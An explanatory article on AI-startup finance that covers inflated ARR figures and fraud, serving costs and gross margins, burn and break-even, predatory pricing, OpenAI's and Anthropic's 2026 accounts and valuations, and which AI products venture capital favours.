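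If investors mark down every startup's annual recurring revenue (ARR), honest founders lose out, just as they do when investors assume that every startup runs discount campaigns. A founder who has counted revenue strictly should therefore offer investors the customer list early.

Many other people must decide without seeing the books. An engineer may accept a lower salary in return for stock options because of a revenue figure in a press release. A hospital or an insurer may build its work around a product because the company that makes it seems large enough to last. Small investors who join a round late often rely on the lead investor's due diligence. A venture fund's backers see the fund's reports, which seldom include the contracts of each company it invests in.

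People who own shares in listed suppliers are in the same position, as the October fall showed. OpenAI was still private and did not have to publish its accounts, but its revenue affected the price of shares that ordinary savers could hold.

An employee or customer can still ask a few of the same questions. A company that won't share its contracts may tell a job candidate how much revenue it recognized last year, how much of its ARR has renewed and how much comes from its largest customer. Clear answers are more useful than a large headline figure, but a refusal proves nothing, since companies have good reasons to keep customer details private.

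### When a loose figure becomes fraud

A founder can choose a flattering measure without breaking the law. But when a company sells shares, whether it is private or listed, US securities law forbids false statements about facts that would matter to an investor, and half-truths that leave out what the investor needs to avoid being misled. In a fraud case, prosecutors generally also have to prove that the person meant to deceive.

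If the founder of the invented startup gives investors the full breakdown of the $12 million, calling it ARR is still wrong, but the investors know what they are buying. If the founder says only that the company has "$12 million of ARR" and lets investors assume that customers are paying that much under yearly contracts, the statement could be a misleading half-truth, depending on what else they were told. If the founder made up the $3 million of signed contracts, the founder is lying, however ARR is defined.

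Intent may be hard to establish because the conventions are so loose. One investor complained to Garfinkle that founders at Y Combinator, a training programme for startups, come to think it is reasonable to annualize their revenue from week nine. Y Combinator did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. A founder who has seen everyone else annualize revenue this way may sincerely believe that investors understand the figure.

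Maddox is much more critical and calls the $3 billion advertising figure fraud. Maddox argues that a company that annualizes its Cyber Monday sales might plead ignorance the next morning, but within two days it has new sales figures and knows whether the pace has continued. Maddox compares the practice to Enron's. The energy company collapsed in 2001 after recording profits it only expected to earn in future years.

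The argument about timing is good and would apply to any company that keeps repeating a one-day figure after sales have dropped. But the accusation goes further than the public evidence. Friar mentioned Cyber Monday and also gave the earlier $2 billion figure, so her audience had reason to treat the $3 billion with caution. Enron also put its estimates in its published accounts, whereas a run rate is an informal figure outside them. Whether OpenAI misled anyone who bought its shares would depend on what it told those buyers.

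Nate, a shopping app, made a more definite claim. It told investors that its AI could complete purchases on shopping websites without human help, and it raised more than $40 million. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. They alleged that the app's true automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines were completing the purchases by hand. An indictment does not establish guilt.

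The charges concern what the technology could do, so they don't settle how a court would treat an inflated ARR figure. They do show that a claim is easier to prosecute when internal records can show whether it is true, as with a claim that software completes most purchases. Whether a three-month pilot counts as recurring revenue is much more open to argument.

Investors can remove some of that room for interpretation before they pay by having the company attach a customer list to the share purchase agreement and promise in the agreement that the list is accurate. The list would give each customer's start date, monthly payments and right to cancel. If a listed contract turns out not to exist, the company has broken its promise, however ARR is defined.

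## Work out what it costs to serve customers and how far off profit is

You can learn a company's revenue from a reliable customer list, but to judge whether the company can make a profit, you also need to know how much it spends each time a customer uses the product.

### Why every use costs money

Once a company has written ordinary software, serving one more customer costs it very little. But an AI product has to run a model for every request. The model reads the request as tokens and produces its answer one token at a time, which ties up expensive chips and uses electricity. A company that runs its own model pays for the chips, while one that rents a model from a supplier such as OpenAI or Anthropic usually pays by the token.

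The cost of serving a customer can rise even when token prices fall. An AI agent fixing a software bug may read dozens of files, try a change, run tests and start again. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* says that customers are giving agents more steps to complete and "using more tokens per task". If the price of a token halves but each task takes three times as many, the task costs 50% more. The extra spending is revenue for Anthropic, but it reduces the margin of a company that buys the tokens and charges its own customers a flat price.

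Suppose an invented coding assistant costs $20 a month, however much a subscriber uses it.

| Subscribers (invented figures) | Number | Monthly model cost per person | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 80 | $5 | $400 |
| Regular users | 15 | $20 | $300 |
| Heavy users | 5 | $140 | $700 |
| All subscribers | 100 | $14 | $1,400 |

The company takes in $2,000 and keeps $600, a gross margin of 30%. Five subscribers account for half its model costs. If they left, gross profit would double to $1,200, but revenue and subscriber numbers would fall, which might look bad to investors.

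The company could limit each subscriber's use, charge for extra use or offer a more expensive plan. OpenAI charged US subscribers $8, $20 or $200 a month for ChatGPT in January 2026, according to Peterson's *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026). An expensive plan mostly attracts people who expect to use the product a lot, so the company can still lose money on them.

Free users add costs but no subscription revenue. If the coding assistant also has 1,000 free users who cost 30 cents a month each, its total cost rises to $1,700 and its margin falls to 15%. Some companies record the cost of free users as marketing, which would leave the reported margin at 30%, so it helps to ask where a company records it. The spending may still make sense. If five free users start paying each month, the company has spent $60 to win each one, and an average subscriber repays that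 in ten months.

### How one company can have two margins

Companies that rent their models seldom publish their margins. More is known about Anthropic, but estimates of its gross margin differ widely. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a report that put the margin above 80%. Peterson notes that this figure excludes the cost of training models and the share of sales that goes to distributors, such as cloud companies that resell them. Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook (2026) used data on computing to estimate a margin of about 44% for the second quarter.

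Anthropic's accounts help explain the gap. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion and computing spending of $5.6 billion. Even if Anthropic counted all that computing, including training, as a cost of serving customers, it would have kept about 52% of revenue. Fees to cloud marketplaces took almost another 8% in 2025. PitchBook's 44% is therefore close to what remains after subtracting all computing and marketplace fees, while the 80% figure leaves out much of that spending.

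The higher figure, after subtracting distributors' fees, better shows whether one more customer adds to profit. The lower figure is more useful for judging whether the whole business can cover its costs, because a model developer that stopped training would soon have an outdated product. Computing took a larger share of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. The research firm Sacra puts revenue at 1.72 times computing costs, down from 2.08 times, so computing took about 58 cents of each dollar.

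### From gross margin to break-even

Harrow, another invented company, sells a coding tool that runs on a rented model. It brings in $20 million of revenue a year, pays its model supplier $14 million and spends $30 million on everything else, mainly salaries and marketing. It has $48 million in the bank.

Harrow keeps $6 million after model costs, so its gross margin is 30%. After its other $30 million of spending, it burns $24 million a year and has two years of runway. If its yearly revenue grew by $12 million while it burned that money, it burned $2 for each dollar of new revenue. Investors call this ratio the burn multiple.

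A burn multiple of 2 means little without the gross margin. Harrow burns $2 for each dollar of annual revenue it adds. At a 30% margin, that dollar brings in 30 cents of gross profit a year, so Harrow needs nearly seven years to recover the $2. At 60%, it would need just over three.

To break even, Harrow's gross profit has to cover its other spending:

break-even revenue = other spending ÷ gross margin

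| Harrow (invented figures) | 30% margin | 60% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit on $20 million of revenue | $6 million | $12 million |
| Yearly burn | $24 million | $18 million |
| Runway | 2 years | 2 years 8 months |
| Burn per dollar of new revenue | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| Break-even revenue | $100 million | $50 million |

Suppose revenue keeps growing by $12 million a year and other spending stays at $30 million. With a 30% margin, Harrow runs out of money early in the third year, when its revenue is still less than half of what it needs to break even. With a 60% margin, it makes a profit in the fourth year without another funding round and never has less than about $15 million in the bank. Keeping other spending at $30 million is a generous assumption, since faster sales usually require more salespeople.

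Harrow's new customers add $3.6 million of gross profit a year. Harrow could get the same amount by raising the gross margin on its existing $20 million of revenue from 30% to 48%, but investors who look mainly at growth would hardly notice the improvement.

To reach a 60% gross margin with its current customers, Harrow has to cut its model bill from $14 million to $8 million or raise prices by 75% without losing any of them. Cutting the bill may be easier. Harrow could reuse saved answers to common requests, send simple requests to a cheaper model or negotiate with its supplier. If the supplier has an 80% gross margin, serving Harrow costs it only $2.8 million, so it could charge less. But the supplier also has to pay for training and may have no reason to lower its price, especially if it sells a competing coding tool.

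### When a loss is an investment

Selling below cost can make sense if serving customers will soon become cheaper. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and costs $25 to serve, so the company loses $60 over the first year. If the monthly cost then halves to $12.50, the company earns $7.50 a month and recovers its loss in eight months.

But competitors' costs fall too. If they cut their prices and the company has to lower its own to $14, it earns only $1.50 a month and needs 40 months to recover the same $60. A founder who forecasts profit from cheaper computing therefore also has to explain why the company will be able to keep its price.

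AI companies were already cutting prices in 2026. OpenAI lowered the monthly price of a business seat from $25 to $20. Price reductions on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, according to the company's filing, as summarized in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). On a service run by the cloud company Vercel, customers used almost twice as many OpenAI tokens in July as in June, but Peterson calculates that the value of those tokens at published prices rose by only about 15%. Vercel's customers may not be typical, but the example shows how much faster use can grow than revenue.

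If costs stay where they are, the company has to raise its price, and recovering its early losses depends on how many customers stay. Suppose it loses $5 a month on each of 1,000 customers for a year, $60,000 in total, and then doubles the price from $20 to $40. If 600 customers stay, they generate $9,000 a month in profit after the cost of serving them, which recovers the loss in about seven months. If only 100 stay, recovering it takes 40 months, and the company has spent most of the money on customers who wanted a bargain.

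A founder can find out without waiting a year. The company can charge a small, randomly chosen group of new customers the full price now, then compare how many sign up and how long they stay with the same figures for other new customers.

A company can also learn from serving customers at a loss. After handling a million requests, it may discover which ones a cheap model can answer and which mistakes make customers leave. The losses should count as an investment only if this knowledge lowers the cost per completed task or improves retention. If neither has improved after a year of heavy use, learning is a weak reason to keep losing money on each customer.

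### Using investors' money to drive out rivals

A company can also use predatory pricing, which means selling below cost to drive out rivals and then raising prices. In the US, a plaintiff has to show that the company priced below an appropriate measure of its costs and had a realistic chance of recovering its losses later. Few plaintiffs succeed. The Supreme Court wrote in 1986 that such schemes are "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful".

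Matthew Wansley and Samuel Weinstein argue in *Venture Predation* (2023) that the usual objection to predatory pricing, that a company bears certain losses now for uncertain profits later, overlooks how venture-backed companies work. A founder and an early investor can sell their shares before anyone knows whether those profits will arrive. They only have to persuade later investors that the company will be able to raise its prices.

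Suppose an early fund pays $10 million for shares in a company that uses money from later funding rounds to sell below cost. Two rivals shut down, revenue rises sharply, and new investors pay the early fund $300 million for its shares because they expect the company to face little competition and charge high prices. If new rivals then appear and keep prices low, the later investors lose most of their money, but the early fund keeps its $300 million. Wansley and Weinstein think this strategy can harm consumers and draw capital away from better products. Their main example is the ride-hailing company Uber, which subsidized fares for years.

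One objection is that the scheme depends on later investors paying too much. Professional investors know that rivals can return, and if they price that risk correctly, the early fund gains nothing from failed predation. Wansley and Weinstein's argument is stronger when a few optimistic buyers can set the price, as in a private round.

Another objection is that ordinary competition looks much the same. A new company often has to charge less than its costs until it has enough customers to spread them over, and customers benefit in the meantime. A strict rule against pricing below cost would protect large companies whose costs are already low. Uber's first yearly operating profit as a public company, in 2023, could mean that its subsidies built an efficient business, that weaker competition let it raise fares, or both.

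AI model developers seem fairly unlikely to recover their losses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have plenty of money, and customers can also use open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can run. Peterson cites 2025 research showing that some customers switch between providers of the same open model when prices change. But newcomers need computing power and training data that are hard to get, so if only one or two leading developers remained, prices could rise and stay high.

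A company can make a large loss without selling below cost in the legal sense. Most of the loss may come from research and training, which a court might leave out when comparing a price with the cost of serving a customer. Anthropic's gross margin is positive on either estimate, so its average paying customer covers the direct cost of service, though some heavy users on flat plans may not.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

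OpenAI and Anthropic both grew by nearly half between the second and third quarters of 2026, but OpenAI spent more than twice its revenue.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | $10.9 billion loss | About $2.5 billion profit |
| Result per dollar of revenue | $1.09 loss | 15 cents profit |
| Result per dollar in the second quarter | $1.50 loss | 19 cents profit |
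| Added cost for each added dollar of revenue | About $1.25 | About 94 cents |

The last row compares the third quarter with the second. OpenAI's revenue rose by about $3.3 billion and its costs by about $4.1 billion, so its total loss grew even though it lost less per dollar of revenue. Comparisons between the companies are rough, partly because they may record sales through cloud partners differently.

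"Adjusted" profit also leaves out some real costs. OpenAI's adjusted loss of $10.9 billion excludes $2.6 billion in share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Paying staff in shares uses no cash, but it dilutes the other shareholders. With that pay included, OpenAI lost about $1.35 per dollar of revenue.

The comparable loss for 2025 was about $1.60 per dollar of revenue. OpenAI's leaked accounts for that year show $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing at the time. OpenAI is getting closer to profit by this measure, but Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, quotes the Journal's judgement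 that it "remains far off from profitability".

If we use the adjusted loss as a stand-in for burn, OpenAI lost about 80 cents in the third quarter for each dollar it added to annualized revenue, a much better ratio than Harrow's. That ratio depends on fast growth. If OpenAI's annualized revenue was no higher at the end of November than two months earlier, as the Journal reported, the company was still losing money without adding any annualized revenue.

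OpenAI doesn't expect to cover its costs soon. In September, the Financial Times reported on a private presentation in which the company projected that it would spend $278 billion more cash than it brought in from 2026 to 2030. The $122 billion that investors committed in March would cover less than half of that shortfall. OpenAI also forecast $350 billion of revenue in 2030. If it misses that forecast, it will need to raise more money or cut its spending on computing, which it put at $856 billion.

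Whether Anthropic is profitable depends on the measure. It reported a net loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, nearly all of it from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. As Anthropic's value rose, the shares it owed to the lenders became more valuable, and accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss, even though it paid out no cash. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in those six months, and it spent $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets, which left about $3.45 billion.

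Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the cash figures that Anthropic is profitable. That is reasonable for cash in the first half, but Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million over the same period, counting share-based pay as an expense. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then lost $567 million in the third.

Two costs explain most of Anthropic's third-quarter loss, according to the amended filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). One was a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations. The other was $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which cost "significantly more" than computing under Anthropic's long contracts. The filing doesn't give the exact difference, but if long contracts had cut that bill by a third, Anthropic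 would have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion.

Anthropic is therefore signing long contracts. By early November, its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure over the next two decades. That averages about $45 billion a year over 20 years, only a little more than Anthropic already spends. Computing cost just under $10 billion in the third quarter, or $39 billion a year at the same pace. But the payments probably won't be even, and the company can't easily get out of many of them. Tully examined seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic has to pay 70%, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity.

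Anthropic's customers have made no promise on that scale. Many large ones had no long-term contract, according to Reuters reporting from September that Peterson cites, and the five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Their recent spending is reassuring. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier, was about 900%, meaning they were spending about nine times as much. But a year of rapid adoption is weak evidence of what they would do in a recession or if a rival offered a better model at half the price.

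Anthropic has plenty of money to absorb a bad year. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its stock-market listing in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares sold for $83 each, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The price was above the $70 to $78 range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the shares ended their first day another 17% higher.

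### The growth that these valuations require

Peterson, an economist at the University of Poitiers, works backwards from each company's valuation to the revenue it would need. The calculation uses OpenAI's $852 billion valuation from March 2026 and Anthropic's $965 billion from May, and treats each as the present value of all the cash the business will ever produce:

*V* = Σ *R*ₜ*m*ₜ / (1 + *r*)ᵗ + *R*₁₀*m*₁₀(1 + *g*) / [(*r* − *g*)(1 + *r*)¹⁰]

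Here *V* is the valuation, *R*ₜ is revenue in year *t*, and *m*ₜ is the cash margin, which is the share of revenue left after all operating costs, taxes and investment. The sum covers the first ten years, and the last term covers all later years. The discount rate *r* lowers the present value of later cash, and *g* is the growth rate of cash after year ten.

In the main case, revenue starts at $24 billion a year for OpenAI and $47 billion for Anthropic. The cash margin rises steadily from −10% to 25%, the discount rate is 15%, and cash grows by 2% a year after the tenth year. OpenAI then needs $1.32 trillion of revenue in year ten, which requires average growth of 49% a year. Anthropic needs $1.47 trillion, which requires 41%.

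For OpenAI, a 25% margin on $1.32 trillion of revenue produces $330 billion of cash in year ten, 2036. All the cash from later years is worth about $2.6 trillion in 2036. At a 15% discount rate, a dollar in ten years is worth about 25 cents today, so the cash from after 2036 accounts for about $640 billion, or three-quarters, of the $852 billion valuation.

| Assumption changed | OpenAI's revenue in year ten | Anthropic's revenue in year ten |
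|---|---|---|
| None (main case) | $1,321 billion | $1,469 billion |
| Cash margin reaches 40% | $797 billion | $879 billion |
| Discount rate is 10% | $571 billion | $638 billion |
| Both of these changes | $347 billion | $386 billion |
| Cash after year ten is worth half as much | $2,168 billion | $2,389 billion |
| The business is worth 25% less than the headline valuation | $982 billion | $1,090 billion |

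With both favourable changes, the required growth falls to 31% a year for OpenAI and 23% for Anthropic, which is much easier to imagine. But a 40% cash margin would be very high. Peterson calculates rough equivalents of 34.5% for ServiceNow, a successful business-software company, and 15.6% for the consulting firm Accenture, and neither company has to keep training frontier models.

The main case overstates OpenAI's cash flow in the early years and probably understates Anthropic's. It gives OpenAI a total cash surplus of $14.6 billion over five years, while the company projects a $278 billion deficit. Putting that deficit into the model raises the revenue OpenAI needs to $1.63 trillion. Anthropic starts at a −10% margin in the model, but its cash surplus in the first half of 2026 was about 21% of revenue. That margin may not last, because Anthropic has begun to buy chips for some data centres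 instead of renting everything.

Doubling the starting revenue lowers the revenue required in year ten by only 2% to 3%, though for OpenAI it would still cut the required growth rate from 49% to about 39% a year. The margin affects the revenue required in year ten much more than the starting revenue does.

Anthropic's listing raised the revenue it would need to justify its valuation. Peterson also tested a $2 trillion valuation, and a straight line between the two sets of results suggests that a $1.5 trillion valuation requires about $2.3 trillion of revenue in the main case and $610 billion in the favourable one. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 42% a year in the main case and 25% in the favourable one, from its third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year. PitchBook set a much earlier date, and estimated that even the $965 billion valuation required $345 billion to $450 billion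 of revenue by 2030, with a gross margin of 40% to 50%.

Flat subscriptions could supply only a small part of this. Peterson imagines OpenAI earning $52.8 billion a year from 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million paid business seats, at least four times as many of each as it reported in February 2026. If OpenAI had no other income, customers who pay by use would have to supply the rest, which is nearly $300 billion in the favourable case and $1.27 trillion in the main one. At the original valuations, the two companies together would need $2.79 trillion in the main case. Gartner, a research firm, forecasts that the world will spend about $1 trillion on AI software and services in 2026.

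OpenAI and Anthropic may find other income, such as advertising, consulting or a share of the profits from drugs that their models help to discover. A consulting business the size of Accenture would supply only about 3% of the cash that either company needs in the main case. Royalties could be worth much more, but Peterson found few public details of what the companies would receive from their scientific partnerships.

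An investor also doesn't have to think either company is likely to follow the required path. A one-in-four chance that OpenAI is worth $4 trillion in today's money would justify a $1 trillion valuation, even if the company would otherwise be worth nothing. But a supplier that builds data centres mainly for OpenAI has to plan for the three-in-four chance that OpenAI falls short.

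## Judge which AI products the funding favours

Few products could earn the revenue that OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations require. Venture funds look for products that might, so they influence which AI products get built. You can predict much of what they favour from how they make money.

### What a fund wants from a product

A fund that depends on multibillion-dollar exits looks for products with a very large potential market. It will turn down a product that can never bring in more than $10 million a year, however likely that product is to succeed.

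A venture fund also wants fast growth that other investors can see. Visible growth leads to the next funding round and a higher valuation for the fund's stake, and the fund has only about ten years to buy and sell its shares. Suppose a company has $1 million of revenue and the fund has to sell its shares in eight years. To reach $1.5 billion of revenue by then, the company has to grow by about 150% a year. At 40% a year, a rate most business owners would be very happy with, it would reach about $15 million.

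Venture funding favours products that can use a lot of capital. A $500 million fund that pays $100 million in fees and backs 30 companies has to put an average of about $13 million into each. A founder who needs $2 million takes up nearly as much of a partner's time as one who needs $50 million.

Finally, the company needs a story that investors will believe without revenue, because it may have to raise money several times before it sells much. Having no revenue can even raise its valuation. An investor who sees $500,000 of revenue might multiply it by 20 and value the company at $10 million. Without revenue, the investor has to guess. If the guess is a 1% chance of a $100 billion company, that chance is worth $1 billion, and nobody can prove that the chance is really 0.1%.

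### A tool for lift inspectors and an agent for offices

Consider two invented products. One drafts safety reports for firms that inspect lifts. The other is an AI agent that does general office work.

| Invented figures | Lift-inspection tool | Office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Possible customers | 10,000 firms | 100 million workers |
| Yearly price | $1,000 | $300 |
| Yearly revenue if everyone bought it | $10 million | $30 billion |
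| Expected spending | $2 million | $50 million |
| Chance of success | 50% | 2% |
| Value if it succeeds | $20 million | $10 billion |
| Expected value | $10 million | $200 million |
| Expected value per dollar spent | $5 | $4 |

The lift tool is the better investment per dollar, but a fund with $400 million to invest would need 200 products like it, more than any small group of partners could choose and supervise. The office agent has an expected gain of $150 million, compared with $8 million for the lift tool, so a large fund will choose the agent.

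That choice is reasonable and harms neither company. The harm starts if the lift tool's founder changes the product to suit the fund. Suppose the founder proposes an agent for every kind of building inspection, which would cost $15 million and have a 0.1% chance of being worth $10 billion. Its expected value is $10 million, so the expected loss is $5 million. If the founder can raise money for this plan but not for the narrow tool, as may happen, then funding is misaligned with profitability.

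Venture funding also disfavours products whose value takes a long time to prove, such as a hospital tool that doctors will buy only after a two-year trial. But venture investors have funded drug companies through many years without sales, because clinical trials show progress and a successful drug can be worth billions. Slow sales therefore matter most when the potential payoff is modest.

### Models, infrastructure and applications

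Most AI funding goes to companies that can spend large amounts. AI companies raised $258.7 billion worldwide in 2025, according to the OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026). That was 61% of all venture capital, up from 30% in 2022. IT infrastructure and hosting companies received $109.3 billion, about 42% of the AI total.

Model developers raised even more in early 2026. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog and so a weak source, puts their total at $178 billion in 24 deals in the first quarter. OpenAI raised $122 billion of it, and the other 23 deals averaged about $2.4 billion each. Digital Applied and the OECD may classify companies differently, so their totals can't be combined into one breakdown.

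By the third quarter, AI's share of worldwide venture funding was 64%, or $102 billion, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). The aerospace, robotics, data centre, semiconductor and energy sectors each raised at least $10 billion. Half of all the money went to companies founded since 2022.

Applications can attract large sums too, especially in coding. Text products had received the most money among generative AI applications by late 2025, but funding for coding was growing, according to S&P Global (2025). Coding companies such as Anysphere, which makes Cursor, typically use other companies' models and spend heavily on them. Their products have a large market and can grow very quickly. SpaceX's $60 billion offer for Cursor showed that an application could produce an exit large enough for almost any fund. But S&P Global also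 quotes a warning that "churn can be extremely high", so a company may lose many customers even if its reported revenue is accurate.

These totals fit the prediction, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Training a model costs far more than building an application, so model developers would receive more money even if investors liked both equally. Much of the money also comes from cloud companies and sovereign funds, which have their own reasons to invest.

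The number of deals made by ordinary venture firms is a better test. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* tracks early deals involving 15 leading venture firms, which took part in 874 such deals worth $33.1 billion in 2025. In the fourth quarter, 51.6% of these deals were in AI, a higher share than in the wider market. Robotics companies accounted for the largest share of AI deals in 2025, at 11.4%, according to CB Insights' *The State of AI report* (2026). This also fits, because robots are expensive to develop and could sell in very large markets.

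AI companies are also more likely to raise money again. According to PitchBook-NVCA data, 12.1% of US AI companies that raised their first venture round in 2025 had raised a second by June 2026, compared with 6.9% of non-AI companies. Investors may favour AI companies, or these companies may run out of money sooner.

### Very large first rounds

Some research companies raise huge sums before they have anything to sell. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, and three other long-time Google researchers founded Discovery Loop in August 2026 to build AI that solves problems in machine learning, science and engineering. In December the company announced a $1.2 billion seed round. By comparison, Marlow, the invented insurance-software company, raised $2.5 million in its first round.

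Dean (2026) explains in *Our Seed Round* that the money is for assembling a team and building systems that help researchers and engineers solve harder problems. The company has raised about $28 million for each of its 43 people. That would pay for them for 14 years if each cost $2 million a year, so much of the money is probably for computing power and further hiring. Dean reports that AI agents have already run more than 5,000 automated attempts to improve the company's models and other systems.

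Discovery Loop has shared early results with a few companies, but it has not disclosed a valuation, and its commercial plans "remain undefined", according to *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026). Dean writes that the team is at least ten times as productive per person as others, but doesn't say what measures he based this on. An investor has to judge the company mainly by its founders, who have unusually strong records. In the AngelList experiment too, facts about the team were what drew experienced angel investors to very young companies.

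Safe Superintelligence went further by planning to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company with two others in 2024. It told Reuters that year that it would spend its first $1 billion on computing power and researchers. Press reports put its valuation at $5 billion in September 2024 and $32 billion the following April, which gave early investors a sixfold markup on paper before the company had sold anything.

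PitchBook's *Q3 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* (2025) counts two rounds totalling $4 billion as seed funding: a later one by Safe Superintelligence and one by Thinking Machines Lab, a research company led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. A few months later, Thinking Machines began offering a product, a service for adapting existing models. Safe Superintelligence raised another $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times.

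A very large first round can reduce the pressure to impress investors. If Discovery Loop spent $300 million a year, an invented figure, its $1.2 billion would last four years, and its founders would have little reason to rush out a product to show growth. But investors who provide all the money at the start can't withhold any if the research fails. They also need a very large exit. If they received 20% of the company for their $1.2 billion and were never diluted, the company would have to be worth $18 billion for them to triple their money.

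Early funding has been a poor predictor of lasting success in this field. S&P Global (2026) reviewed 14 generative AI startups that had been front-runners two years earlier, most of them well-funded model developers. OpenAI and Anthropic still dominate the funding, and S&P Global expects more "hollowed-out labs" as larger firms hire away weaker companies' staff.

### The case for abundant money

The best evidence that plentiful venture money does some good comes from Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf's *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013). Among startups that raised their first venture money between 1985 and 2004, they compared those funded in hot markets, when investors were backing many companies, with those funded in quieter periods.

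Startups funded in hot markets were more likely to fail. But those that went public were worth more on the day they listed and had more patents, which later inventors cited more often. The pattern held even for the most experienced investors, so careless newcomers can't fully explain it.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf attribute the pattern to the risk that a promising company will be unable to raise its next round. In a quiet market, an investor who funds the first experiment may find nobody to fund the second, so investors avoid unfamiliar ideas that need several rounds. When money is plentiful, this risk falls and they can back more unusual ideas.

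To test whether good ideas attract the money instead, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used changes in fundraising by buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension schemes and other backers often change how much they invest in buyout and venture funds together, for reasons unrelated to the quality of new startups. The results suggested that the extra money itself moved investors towards riskier and more original companies.

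More failures can therefore come with better results overall. Suppose 30 of 100 startups succeed in a quiet market and are worth $100 million each, or $3 billion in total. If only 20 succeed in a hot market but are worth $200 million each, the total rises to $4 billion. If they are worth $130 million each, it falls to $2.6 billion. Patents are also a poor measure of profit, since a company can invent something valuable and still sell it at a loss.

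The 2026 market is hot by Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's measure, with first rounds on course for a record. Their finding is a good reason to expect the AI boom to produce some valuable companies along with many failures. It gives less support to the very largest rounds, because it concerns how many startups get first funding, not how much money a few of them receive.

### The AI label

Founders have an incentive to call their companies AI companies because investors pay more for them. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q3 2025* (2025) warned that companies without AI products could struggle to raise money.

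The clearest evidence of mislabelling comes from *The State of AI* (2019), for which MMC Ventures, a London venture firm, examined 2,830 European startups classed as AI companies. In about 40% of them, it found no evidence that AI was an important part of what the company offered. AI startups tended to raise 15% to 50% more than other software companies. Outside analysts had applied some of the labels, so the founders had not necessarily misled anyone.

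Stock-market investors fell for a similar label in the dot-com boom. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied companies that changed to internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. The companies' shares beat the market by about 74% over the ten days around the announcement, and the gain was similar whether or not the company did much business online.

The AI label is less informative to investors in 2026, because almost any software company can add a feature that calls a language model. A more useful test is what customers would lose if the company removed the AI. Marlow's software could no longer read claims without its model, whereas an accounting program would still do the accounts without its chatbot.

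### Many companies with the same product

More than a third of cybersecurity seed deals in the third quarter of 2026 went to AI security startups, even though the total number of cybersecurity seed deals was falling (Zorz, 2026, *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*). These startups may do quite different things, so the figure shows that investors concentrated on a theme, but not necessarily on identical products.

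Nisha Dua, of the early-stage firm BBG Ventures, argues that many investors are crowding into a "commodity middle" of general AI tools, products that do one small task, and wrappers, which add little to another company's model. She made the argument in an interview with the law firm Dentons, published in the second-quarter PitchBook-NVCA report. Her firm presents itself as an alternative to such investors, so she has an interest in the claim.

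Each investor can have a good reason to fund a product that many other companies are building. Suppose ten companies spend $100 million each on the same product, and one of them will win a market worth $3 billion. Each has a one-in-ten chance, worth $300 million, so each investment looks sound. If another 20 companies join, each chance is worth only $100 million, and together the companies spend the full $3 billion they are competing for.

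The winner's profits may also shrink, because 30 well-funded companies can cut prices for years. An investor who judges each company separately will miss this. A founder should therefore count the funded rivals before relying on a forecast of future margins. Customers, however, get lower prices and more choice while the money lasts.

### New companies where venture capital is scarce

Funds' preferences matter less if people can build AI products without their money. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) studied whether generative AI led to more new US companies. It measured how much of each industry's work people were already doing with AI, mainly from records of what users asked Anthropic's Claude to do. It compared industries above and below the median on this measure, before and after generative AI tools became widely available in late 2022.

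The number of new companies rose over 20% more in the exposed industries. Government data on business applications, which cover only about 20 broad sectors, showed a smaller gap of 3.8%. The two groups had followed similar trends before late 2022, and the results held after the researchers allowed for how hard the pandemic had hit each industry.

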